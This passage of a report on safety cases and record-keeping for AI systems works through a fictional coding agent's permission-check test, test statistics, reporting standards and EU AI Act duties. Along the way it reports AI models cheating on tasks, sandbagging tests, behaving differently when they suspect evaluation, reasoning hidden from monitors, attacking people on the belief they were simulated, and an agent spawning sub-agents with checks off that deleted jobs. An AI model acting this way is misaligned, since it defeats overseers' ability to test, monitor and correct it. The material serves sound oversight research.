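| Surrounding software | Copy of the production system with dummy data; automated reviewer and human approval switched off |
| Test items | All 410 attempts to destroy production data in the agent's logs for the 25 months to 31 May 2026 |
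| Number of attempts | One replay of each command |
| Effort to make the check fail | Replay only; no disguised commands |
| Grader and error rate | Script that counts a command as missed if the check let it through; engineers reviewed all 400 scored commands and corrected 3 (0.75%) |
| Excluded runs | 10 commands that the log had cut short, listed individually |
| Baseline | No human does this job; version 4.0 of the check missed 36 of the same 400 commands |
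| Pass mark | Upper end of the 95% interval no higher than 10%; fixed on 18 May 2026 |
| Result | 20 of 400 missed, or 5% (95% interval 2.9% to 7.1%); pass |
| Transcripts | All 410 commands, with each task's permissions and the check's decision where there was one |

An outsider can use these entries to test whether the exclusions decided the result. If the check had missed all 10 excluded commands, it would have missed 30 of 410, or 7.3%, with an upper limit of 9.8%, and would still have passed. Even so, a check that misses 1 command in 20 is far from 1 in 500, so the other two safeguards have to make up the difference.

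### Repeating a test when outputs vary

The permission check is a fixed program, so replaying the same 400 commands against the same version and rules should produce the same 20 misses. If a repeat gives 19 misses, or a different set of 20, either something has changed or the record is wrong. In any evaluation, the prompts, settings and number of runs should also match the original exactly, and an outsider who adds up the scores from the stored transcripts should get the same total.

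A language model's answers vary, so its scores need only agree within a statistical interval. The same is true of the permission check if an outsider tries it on new commands. If *p* is the share of failures and *n* the number of trials, the usual approximation is:

**95% interval = p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) ÷ n]**

For 20 misses in 400, *p* is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.0109, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9% to 7.1%. Long-run miss rates in this range are reasonably compatible with the result. Smaller tests give much wider intervals. For the 9 runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 went outside its task, the interval is roughly 9% to 33%.

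The outsider's own result also varies by chance, so it would be too strict to require it to fall between 2.9% and 7.1%. Two results are consistent if they differ by no more than:

**1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂]**

By this test, 10 to 33 misses in a new set of 400 commands would be consistent with the original 20. An outsider who counted 30 misses and compared that count with the first interval, which has an upper limit of 28, would wrongly report that the original result had not been reproduced.

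When failures are very few, both formulas become unreliable and other methods are needed. The formulas also assume that the trials are independent. Suppose the 400 commands came from 80 badly configured projects, five from each, and the check always caught or missed all five together. The company would have only 80 independent observations, and the interval would be more than twice as wide. The record should therefore show where each command came from. When an outsider reruns a language model on the original prompts, the scores should agree more closely than the second formula allows, because the prompts do not vary between runs.

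### STREAM and the scores of published reports

STREAM is the most detailed attempt to turn such a list into a standard for published reports. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover the threat the test concerns, how the testers built and graded it, elicitation, results, baselines and interpretation. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so at most 23 apply to any one test. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. Where details are too dangerous to publish, the developer can give them to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead.

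The first version covers only question-based tests of chemical and biological knowledge, although its authors think it would be fairly simple to extend to areas such as cybersecurity. It grades the reporting, not the quality of the test, so a badly designed evaluation could earn full marks.

Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more of the reports, and 8 of these were fully met. No report met that many for any single test. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of the 22 that applied to a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

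All three reports failed the remaining seven criteria. None gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. An outsider cannot repeat the test without knowing how the developer did the elicitation. Nobody can say that the developer's conclusion has been proved wrong if the report doesn't state what result would do so.

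These scores need some caution because all three scorers had helped to write STREAM, and they acknowledge that applying it took judgement. Two of them scored most tests separately before the group settled disagreements, though, and the companies had a chance to object. The reports also came out before the standard, so the developers were not trying to meet it, and several generations of models have followed. On the other hand, the scorers had picked companies already among the most open. Some competitors had published too little to score, or nothing.

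### Complete records of misleading tests

Even a full record of a test will not help if the model was trained on text that includes the questions and answers, because the model may recall the answers without having the skill. Developers keep some tests private to avoid this problem, known as contamination, but that makes the tests harder for outsiders to repeat. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single sample question as a compromise.

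The coding agent's permission check could have the same problem even without a language model. If engineers wrote its rules after studying the 400 logged commands, a miss rate of 5% is weak evidence of how the check handles commands they have never seen. A reviewer could compare the miss rates for commands logged before and after the last change to the rules.

A test can also use a proxy, a task that stands in for the real one. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that Google DeepMind relied on proxy tasks to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. Replaying old commands is also a proxy. Many of those commands came from earlier versions of the agent, and a new version might delete data through a tool that the earlier ones never used.

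A model may also do badly on a test on purpose. If a developer will restrict any model that shows skill at hacking, a model that understands this has a reason to fail the hacking test. If it does, its score will look the same as that of a model without the skill.

Transcripts can expose such a choice if the model writes down its reasoning, but newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. UK AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for the models it had tested before. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网科技 notes that the institute studied this only under explicit instruction and gave no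 figures for how often it happens in ordinary use. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind these findings, concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested, which matters most when the model then behaves differently. 凤凰网科技 reported in December 2026 that in 96% of runs in one of UK AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

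The 96% figure is the share of tests in which the model considered whether it was being tested. It does not show how often the model concluded that it was, or acted on that conclusion. If the model considered the question just as often in real tasks, doing so would not help it tell tests from real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, an earlier study by the institute's researchers (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), therefore examined whether models could distinguish the two, as well as how readily they tried.

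In an experiment by peralice, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a programming task that offered an obvious way to cheat. When peralice added the sentence "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" to the start of the prompt, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence reduced the previous version's rate, that of Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one artificial task and took a few days, and peralice calls the findings tentative. If the findings hold, a developer could report either 34% or 7% for the same model, and only the full text of the prompt would explain the difference.

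To look for effects of evaluation awareness, Anthropic's investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, and an AI judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of audit transcripts reached the scoring threshold, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company hardly estimates how the choices changed, or even whether they changed for the better. The objection is fair, because a reader who knows that 43% of the transcripts were affected, but not in which direction, cannot correct for the effect.

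Awareness of being tested can also make a model's behaviour worse. After the July incident, UK AISI's researchers rebuilt the test as a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test deserves less weight, since the model might be behaving well because of that suspicion.

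XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the difference. To settle this, somebody has to run the same test with and without signs that it is a test and record how the results differ, because better records of the original runs would not be enough. UK AISI has built software that imitates real working environments, so that models see fewer signs that they are being tested.

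For the coding agent, awareness of being tested affects only some of the tests. The permission check cannot recognise a test, and the rate of 1 attempt in 10,000 tasks comes from logs of real work. The staged attempts in R5, which send destructive commands through all three safeguards, are more likely to be affected, because the automated reviewer is an AI model and might be stricter when it recognises a test. The company could compare the reviewer's decisions on staged commands with its decisions on similar real ones.

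### Whether behavioural tests can support the claims

In May 2026, Seth and Sankarapu made a general argument from this difficulty in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They write that laws and official frameworks increasingly require evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will not take early steps towards escaping human control, and has limited catastrophic abilities. Behavioural tests show only what a model does. A model that hides an objective during tests produces the same results as a model that never had one, so the results cannot prove that the objective is absent.

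They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence does not support it. A fragile claim may still be true. They consider behavioural tests sufficient to show that a model has an ability or to put bounds on its bias.

The argument holds for a model that conceals perfectly. For other models, the value of a passed test depends on how often the model recognises that it is being tested, as the measure of evidential weight used in safety cases shows. Suppose a harmless model passes a test 99% of the time, while a model with a hidden objective passes every test it recognises and half of the others. If the second model recognises 90% of tests, it passes 95% of the time overall, and a pass has a weight of about 0.02, which is almost nothing. If it recognises only 10%, it passes 55% of the time, and the weight rises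 to 0.29. "Cannot verify" is therefore right if verification means proof, but behavioural evidence gains value as tests become more realistic. A failed test is informative at any level of realism, as Mythos 5's attacks were.

The claim about what governance demands is the weaker part of the argument. Seth and Sankarapu list 21 laws, frameworks and other instruments but checked only four entries against the primary legal text. In their account, California's SB-53, a transparency law for the most advanced models, requires developers to report how they assessed catastrophic risks and to give notice of serious incidents. Neither requirement mentions hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu treat the report as meaningful only if the model has no such objectives, and they give the law their worst rating because nobody can verify this. A legislator could answer that the law requires disclosure, which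 developers can provide.

As a remedy, they propose adding evidence from inside the model to the voluntary testing that developers already allow. They would combine three kinds:

- A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for signs of a property, such as deception, in the model's internal activity.
- Activation patching replaces part of that activity with activity from a different input, to find out which parts cause a behaviour.
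- A before-and-after comparison checks whether the relevant feature appeared during safety training.

An independent body would set minimum scores beforehand, and the verifier would publish the outcome even if the result did not repeat. Earlier research found probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even probes this accurate would produce many false alarms if deception were rare. If 100 of 100,000 responses were deceptive, a probe that caught 95 of them would also flag about 1,000 honest ones.

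Seth and Sankarapu keep the scheme voluntary in response to the objection that such methods are too immature. They consider most of it feasible today for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not for the largest. In their view, the strongest objection is that internal evidence could be fragile too, since a probe may give repeatable results without detecting what matters, and a developer could train a model to satisfy it. They reply that several independent methods are harder to fool than one. If the trial fails, they think governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

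The proposed trial is also limited to behavioural claims that a verifier can settle using a set of test cases, such as that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. It could strengthen the evidence for such claims, but it would not directly test for hidden objectives, which are the paper's starting point.

Another option is to claim less about the model. A developer can design safeguards that limit the damage even if the model has bad objectives, an approach known as AI control. Seth and Sankarapu regard this as complementary, because it supports a claim about the safeguards rather than about the model's own properties. The coding agent's safety case mostly takes this form. Its main claim is that the agent destroys production data no more than 0.4 times a year, and it includes no claim that the agent means well. But the safety case still depends on the agent's behaviour,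 because the 400 logged commands look like honest mistakes, and an agent trying to delete data would choose the commands that the permission check misses.

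## Recording decisions, changes and the working of safeguards

A test shows how well a safeguard works while it is running. In daily use, someone may have switched it off for certain users, or a new tool may have created a way to bypass it. A reviewer therefore also needs records of whether the developer followed its own procedure and whether the tested safeguards were running.

The coding agent's permission check blocked 95% of destructive commands in its test. Suppose the check runs on only 90% of tasks, and the agent attempts destructive commands equally often with and without it. The check then stops 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of all attempts, so its real miss rate is 14.5%, almost three times the tested 5%. A much smaller gap would use up the whole risk target if it affected every safeguard. If all three were off in 1 task out of 500, or 4,000 tasks a year, the agent would make 0.4 unguarded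 attempts a year, which would reach the target even if the safeguards never failed elsewhere.

Real use also reveals failures that no test looked for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks, which the company first gave to a limited group of staff. During this use, the model failed in new ways that the pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new evaluations.

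### Decisions and dissent

A decision record should let an outsider reconstruct what the decision-makers knew at the time, including which documents they had read and which objections they had heard. It should keep the experts' recommendation separate from the final decision. At OpenAI, leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions on safeguards. If the record held only the final decision, a reviewer could not tell whether leadership had overruled its experts.

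Outsiders sometimes learn of such disagreements only by chance. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's board committee, disclosed in court testimony that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). Anthropic publishes risk reports, which assess the severe risks from its models and its safeguards against them. It had its own model, Claude, review the August 2026 report. That review disclosed that senior people had argued both for and against raising one of the ratings, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

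A recorded objection gives a reviewer a ready-made defeater to investigate. After an accident, the record also shows whether anyone had warned of the cause. This invented entry records the decision that followed the permission-check test of 8 June.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | D-14: accept that permission check 4.1 meets requirement R2 |
| Date and people | 22 June 2026; head of testing recommended, head of safety decided (both named) |
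| Documents read | Test record of 8 June, 40 of the transcripts, hazard log entry H1 |
| Options considered | Accept; accept with conditions; wait for a test with disguised commands |
| Reason | 5% missed, with an upper limit of 7.1% against a pass mark of 10% |
| Dissent | Named security engineer: the authors of the rules may have studied these 400 commands, so the check may miss more new ones |
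| Answer to the dissent | Testers will compare misses on commands logged before and after the last rule change |
| Condition and expiry | Comparison due by 31 July; acceptance lapses on 31 December, or earlier if the check changes |

In August, a reviewer could ask for the comparison. If it did not exist, that would mean the company had accepted the check on a condition it then ignored.

### Exceptions and altered thresholds

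Safeguards interfere with some legitimate work. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that recognise dangerous requests or answers, to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic stated that it let some users work with models whose output these classifiers did not restrict. Someone testing a model's dangerous abilities, for example, needs to see the answers a classifier would block.

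Each exception makes the system differ from the one described in the safety case. The record of an exception needs a scope, a reason, an approver other than the person who requested it, and an end date on which the safeguard restarts automatically. The coding agent's company might record an exception as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exception | E-07: permission check off for one customer's database migration |
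| Reason | The migration needs commands that the check would block |
| Scope | One project, at most 2,000 tasks |
| People | Project lead asked; head of safety approved (both named) |
| Effect on risk | About 0.2 destructive attempts expected; all would reach the automated reviewer, instead of 1 in 20 |
| Substitute safeguard | Two engineers, instead of one, approve each production command |
| Logging | Stays on; each log line carries the number E-07 |
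| Start and end | 6 to 17 July 2026; the check restarts automatically |
| Proof of closure | On 17 July a tester sends a harmless command that the check should block, and files the result |

Some exceptions to safeguards arise without anyone granting them. An Anthropic employee whose AI use was not monitored by the company gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted many jobs. A cybersecurity blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that the company thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Later that month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that the company was building controls to stop employees from accidentally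 running agents with weaker protections.

A change to a threshold needs an equally full record, because it can turn a failure into a pass. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports that, by Anthropic's assessment, Anthropic's models may give such people significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Someone reading only the new wording would not learn that the models might have crossed the old threshold. The record should include both versions, the reason for the change, and whether each current model meets each version.

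In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) accepts that companies must sometimes be able to relax their rules, since they would otherwise never adopt strict ones, but wants a much higher standard for changes made in response to a pending event, such as a model about to cross a threshold in the rules. A reviewer can identify such changes only if the record dates both the change and the test results.

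### Incidents and near misses

An incident record should show when the event began, when a monitor or person noticed it, when someone looked into it, and when it stopped. OpenAI has published most of these times for an incident on 20 September 2026, in which an agent in training exploited a network fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the job, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI now has a central control that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

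Anthropic took about three months to notice the first of its models' intrusions into real systems during cybersecurity tests, which happened in April 2026. Rep. Casar's office noted in a letter that the company began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Sparse monitoring makes such delays likely. Anthropic's monitors check only 0.2% of some internal traffic in which models use tools. A monitor that samples exchanges at random at that rate has an 18% chance of seeing at least one exchange in a run of 100.

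Near misses provide information sooner than accidents do. The coding agent's company tolerates one data loss every two and a half years, which is too rare to learn from. But if the permission check misses 5% of 200 attempts a year, about 10 will get past it and have to be stopped by later safeguards. If the company counts 30 in a year, it knows that the check is missing attempts three times as often as it did in the test, possibly before any data has been lost. OpenAI investigates breaches of its safeguards whether or not they cause harm. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement.

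### Why evidence for one version does not carry over

A test of one version supports a claim about the next only if the two are equivalent in every respect that matters to the claim. The developer has to argue for that equivalence, which often does not hold for AI models. For example, developers rely partly on a model's written reasoning to notice bad intentions. This evidence is weaker if the grading during training took the reasoning into account, because the model may have learned to write whatever scores well. Anthropic found that this had happened by accident, and the share of training episodes affected in one model was a poor guide to the share in the next. According to figures that thezvi quotes, it was 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Claude Mythos Preview and 0.27% for Claude Opus 4.8.

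Change control means recording each change and working out which evidence it affects before the change takes effect. It covers the model and its instructions, tools, surrounding software and safeguards. For the coding agent, the main cases would be these.

| Change | Claims affected | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the agent's language model | C2, C3 | Measure the rate of attempts in a limited trial; repeat the test of the complete system |
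| New rule in the permission check | C3 | Repeat the test of the check and of the complete system |
| Supplier updates the automated reviewer's model | C3 | Repeat the test of the reviewer and of the complete system |
| New tool or database password for the agent | C4 | Search again for unguarded routes to production data |
| Five times as many tasks | C2, C3 | Recalculate: the required risk reduction rises from 500 to 2,500 |

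The change log should also explain why the company did not repeat the other tests, so that a reviewer can tell whether leaving them out was a considered decision or an oversight.

### Expiry dates and reassessment triggers

Evidence can go out of date even if nobody changes the system on purpose, so a safety case needs an expiry date. A simple rule is to use the earliest date when any essential evidence lapses. The coding agent's permission-check decision lasts until 31 December. The search for unguarded routes goes out of date sooner, because engineers keep creating new passwords. If the company did that search on 15 June and trusts it for three months, the safety case expires on 15 September. The record should state what happens then, such as the agent losing access to production data until someone renews the case.

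Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months. Its policy also calls for an update when it releases a new model or within 30 days of creating an internal one, according to a LessWrong post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The reports cannot block a release. The post relays the argument that this makes them more likely to be honest and complete. That is plausible, but some other document must then be able to block a release, and a reviewer needs to know which one.

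Events that should reopen a safety case before it expires include the changes in the table, an incident, an exception that overruns and an accident at another company with a similar system. Some triggers can be numerical, such as ten or more destructive attempts by the coding agent in one week. The agent makes about four a week, so if the attempts are independent, it would reach ten by chance only about once in three years. If a new model made attempts five times as often, there would be about 19 a week, and it would almost certainly reach the trigger in the first week.

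A trigger also needs precise terms. Anthropic promised in its policy to publish a discussion whenever it publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its latest risk report. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called significantly more capable than Opus 4.6, but withheld it from general release. Critics alleged that Anthropic had not published the discussion. Gentic.news explains that the dispute depends on what counts as public deployment.

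### The classifier gap at Anthropic

Anthropic began using classifiers against biological misuse in May 2025, but for about eleven months, until April 2026, the classifiers did not cover the platforms on which contractors gave feedback on its models. According to the August 2026 Risk Report, quoted by The Next Web, roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms, which carried around 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted them, but the screening often would not have stopped even a low-skilled attacker.

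The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged, so none of it reached reviewers. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not consider these platforms as a source of risk, and the company has since corrected that report's rating.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the users had written for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. How reassuring this is depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic could do the search only because it had kept the conversations.

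A coverage count would probably have exposed the gap within days. For each route to a model, it compares the number of exchanges with the number that the classifiers checked. For the contractor platforms, it would have shown about 400,000 exchanges a day and no checks. The number of exchanges has to come from a source that the flag could not disable, such as the servers' count of requests. The count also has to cover all traffic, because a count limited to known risks would have left out these platforms, as the February report did.

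Other records could have helped. An exception entry for the flag would have listed its scope as internal staff, and whoever renewed the entry would have had to check who was using the flag. A daily test that sent a prompt the classifiers should block through each platform would have failed on the first day. A count of flagged conversations would have been a weaker clue, since zero can mean nobody misbehaved. But Sonnet 5 flagged the equivalent of three or four transcripts a day, many of them from people trying to provoke harmful answers, so someone should have questioned months of zeros.

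Anthropic concluded that other, similar problems were now more likely to exist, and it had already found one elsewhere. Filters meant to keep certain transcripts of misbehaving models out of the training data had been misconfigured and removed none of them for several generations of models. thezvi quotes the company as saying it discovered this while investigating a recent model's behaviour. A routine count of what the filters removed could have revealed the fault earlier.

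### Internal audit as a first check

An internal audit team could look for such gaps before an outsider does. Internal audit is a function that examines a company's governance, risk management and controls, and reports directly to the board. It is standard in listed companies. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose adapting it to AI developers, with audits at three levels:

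- Model-level audits examine the model's behaviour and abilities, and whether its classifiers reliably block harmful output.
- System-level audits examine whether access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response work in live operation.
- Governance-level audits examine who can approve a release, override a safeguard or escalate a concern.

A model-level audit could have missed Anthropic's gap, because classifiers can pass every test and still not run on some traffic. A system-level audit that compared traffic with the checks run on it would have been more likely to find the gap.

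Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model comes out roughly every 110 days, so about three would appear between yearly audits. They expect findings about models to go out of date fastest and findings about governance slowest, so they recommend auditing the levels at different intervals.

Showing secret material to employees carries less risk of leaks than showing it to an outside firm, but employees have more reason to please the company. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining the two, with an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. They acknowledge earlier doubts about whether auditors can stay independent in fast-moving companies run by their founders. The external reviewer should therefore treat an internal audit as evidence to test, and ask which findings the board received and what it did about them.

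### OpenAI's reviews between stages

OpenAI ties its reviews to the points where a model gains access to more people and systems. In September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's path into research, staff use and public release, with a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. Each review covers the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI can stop training or withhold the release. The table summarises the stages as 日本時事新聞 describes them.

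| Stage | What the model can reach | Main safeguards | Evidence before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers without internet access | Isolation, monitoring | Tests of the model's behaviour and of how easily people can monitor it, including replays of past coding work |
| Staff use | The internet, staff messages, source code, internal infrastructure | The model's training, classifiers, monitoring | Further safety tests, outside testing of the most capable models, review of alerts from staff use |
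| Public release | Many more users, tasks and settings | The model's training, classifiers, later investigation of misuse | None; monitoring continues |

The main safeguards change from stage to stage, so a record showing that isolation worked in research is of little use for assessing the risk once staff start using the model. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at each stage but need not, so the file should record which decisions it examined.

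Anthropic also holds a review before staff use. thezvi welcomes it but objects that it is much shorter than the review before release, consists mostly of discussions among key people, and relies largely on tests of earlier versions of the model. The blogger suggests holding the main review before staff use, since widespread staff use may be the greatest danger. But staff use can also reveal failures that tests miss, as OpenAI found with its long-running model. A limited trial partly addresses both concerns. Anthropic first used its most capable internal model only in places with better controls. The coding agent's company could likewise try each new version on the company's own projects, with working backups, before giving it access to any customer's data.

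## What laws and standards require to be recorded

Most of the records described so far are voluntary good practice. Some developers must also keep records by law, depending on what they build and where they sell it. The European Union's AI Act has its most detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, policing, health care and critical infrastructure. An EU Code of Practice covers the most advanced general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots and coding agents. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act cover the developers of similar models.

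The table compares the four as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rules and starting date | Main records | Kept for | Who can see them | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems: 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Risk management, technical documentation, quality system, automatic logs | Documents 10 years, logs at least 6 months | Authorities; outside assessors in some cases | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
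| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter: voluntary, but the duties behind it have applied since August 2025 | Model reports, evaluations, key safety decisions | 10 years; some reports 5 | EU AI Office; the public sees some summaries | €15 million or 3% of turnover, for breach of the duties behind the Code |
| SB-53: 1 January 2026 | Safety framework, a report on each new model, incident reports | Full text of redacted documents, 5 years | The public, except for redactions and incident reports | $1 million per violation |
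| RAISE Act: 1 January 2027 | Safety framework, disclosures, incident reports | In the first version, while the model is deployed plus 5 years | The public sees the framework; the state receives incident reports | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

### When the AI Act applies, and to what

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In June, the European Parliament and EU ministers adopted a postponement, as the trade federation Leaseurope (2026) reported. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Its official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets new dates of 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.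 According to the regulation, technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready, which made compliance harder than legislators had expected.

Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. AI agents change often, so how long an agent stays exempt will largely depend on whether a new underlying model counts as a significant change.

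The coding agent would probably fall outside these rules. Writing software for customers is not in itself a high-risk use, and the Act's risk-management duty concerns health, safety and fundamental rights, so the loss of a shop's order records would not clearly count. A customer who made the agent part of a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants, would take on the legal duties. The agent's company would then have to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways of failing, and allow technical access for testing. Under the amended Article 25, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the company can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody is to turn its agent into a high-risk system.

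### An acceptable residual risk, without a number

The European Commission's *Article 9*, an online version of the amended text, requires providers to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, reduce them, and review them throughout the system's life. The residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The article sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk and does not specify who decides. In practice the provider decides first, because it runs the risk management, and an authority may disagree later.

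*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the Commission's original approach to acceptability unworkable and recommended considering reasonableness, costs and benefits. The final text is milder than the draft. It covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, and it requires reduction "as far as technically feasible", but it contains no explicit cost-benefit test. Under the British ALARP principle, the coding agent's company could reject a fourth safeguard as grossly disproportionate in cost, but Article 9 provides no such test.

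Article 9 is more specific about tests. Providers must test a system before selling it, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its purpose. The pass mark for the coding agent's permission check has the right form because the company set it on 18 May, three weeks before the test, and stated it as the upper end of a 95% interval.

No such timing rule applies to the judgement about residual risk. A provider could set every pass mark in advance, add up the results, and only then decide how much risk to accept. If the coding agent's company had never written down its target of 0.4 losses a year, it could have found a rate of 0.9 and called it acceptable. Legislators had good reason not to choose one figure for everything from exam grading to surgical robots, but they could have required each provider to record its own figure, with reasons, before testing began.

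### Technical documentation and the quality system

Article 11 requires documentation that demonstrates compliance, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents. These cover most of what an outsider would ask about a test, including the system's version, the testing procedures and data, the metrics and why they are appropriate, the test logs, and test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". *Annex IV* also requires a description of the risk management system and of relevant changes over the system's life.

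Annex IV has no separate entry for excluded test runs, dissent or temporary exceptions. A provider could supply every listed item for the coding agent and still omit the security engineer's objection to the permission-check test. The Annex also does not require a safety case, so a reviewer may have to reconstruct the provider's argument that the system is safe from hundreds of pages of documentation.

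The quality system in the European Commission's *Article 17* fills some of these gaps. Its 13 required elements include procedures for managing modifications, a schedule of tests, arrangements for keeping records, and a framework that assigns responsibilities. A European standard, prEN 18286, is meant to turn these elements into controls that an organisation can audit. The law firm CMS explains in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* that a provider that follows the standard will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. This presumption begins only when the standard has been adopted and the EU has cited it in its Official Journal.

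### Logs that someone could rewrite

High-risk systems must record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications, and support monitoring once the system is in use. The article lists specific entries only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems have to work out what to log, as the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out.

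Articles 18 and 19 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, set different retention periods for documentation and logs. Article 18 requires providers to keep their technical and quality documentation for 10 years after the system goes on the market. Member states must ensure that authorities can still access this documentation if a provider goes bankrupt. Article 19 requires providers to keep automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months.

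Keeping logs for six months would be too short for the coding agent. The test of its permission check replayed attempts from 25 months of logs, and six months would have supplied only about 100 attempts. With a 5% miss rate, the 95% interval would then have been about 0.7% to 9.3%, with its upper end just below the 10% pass mark. A short retention period also limits investigations. Anthropic's classifier gap on its contractor platforms lasted about eleven months, so a company that kept only six months of conversations could have searched little more than half of that period.

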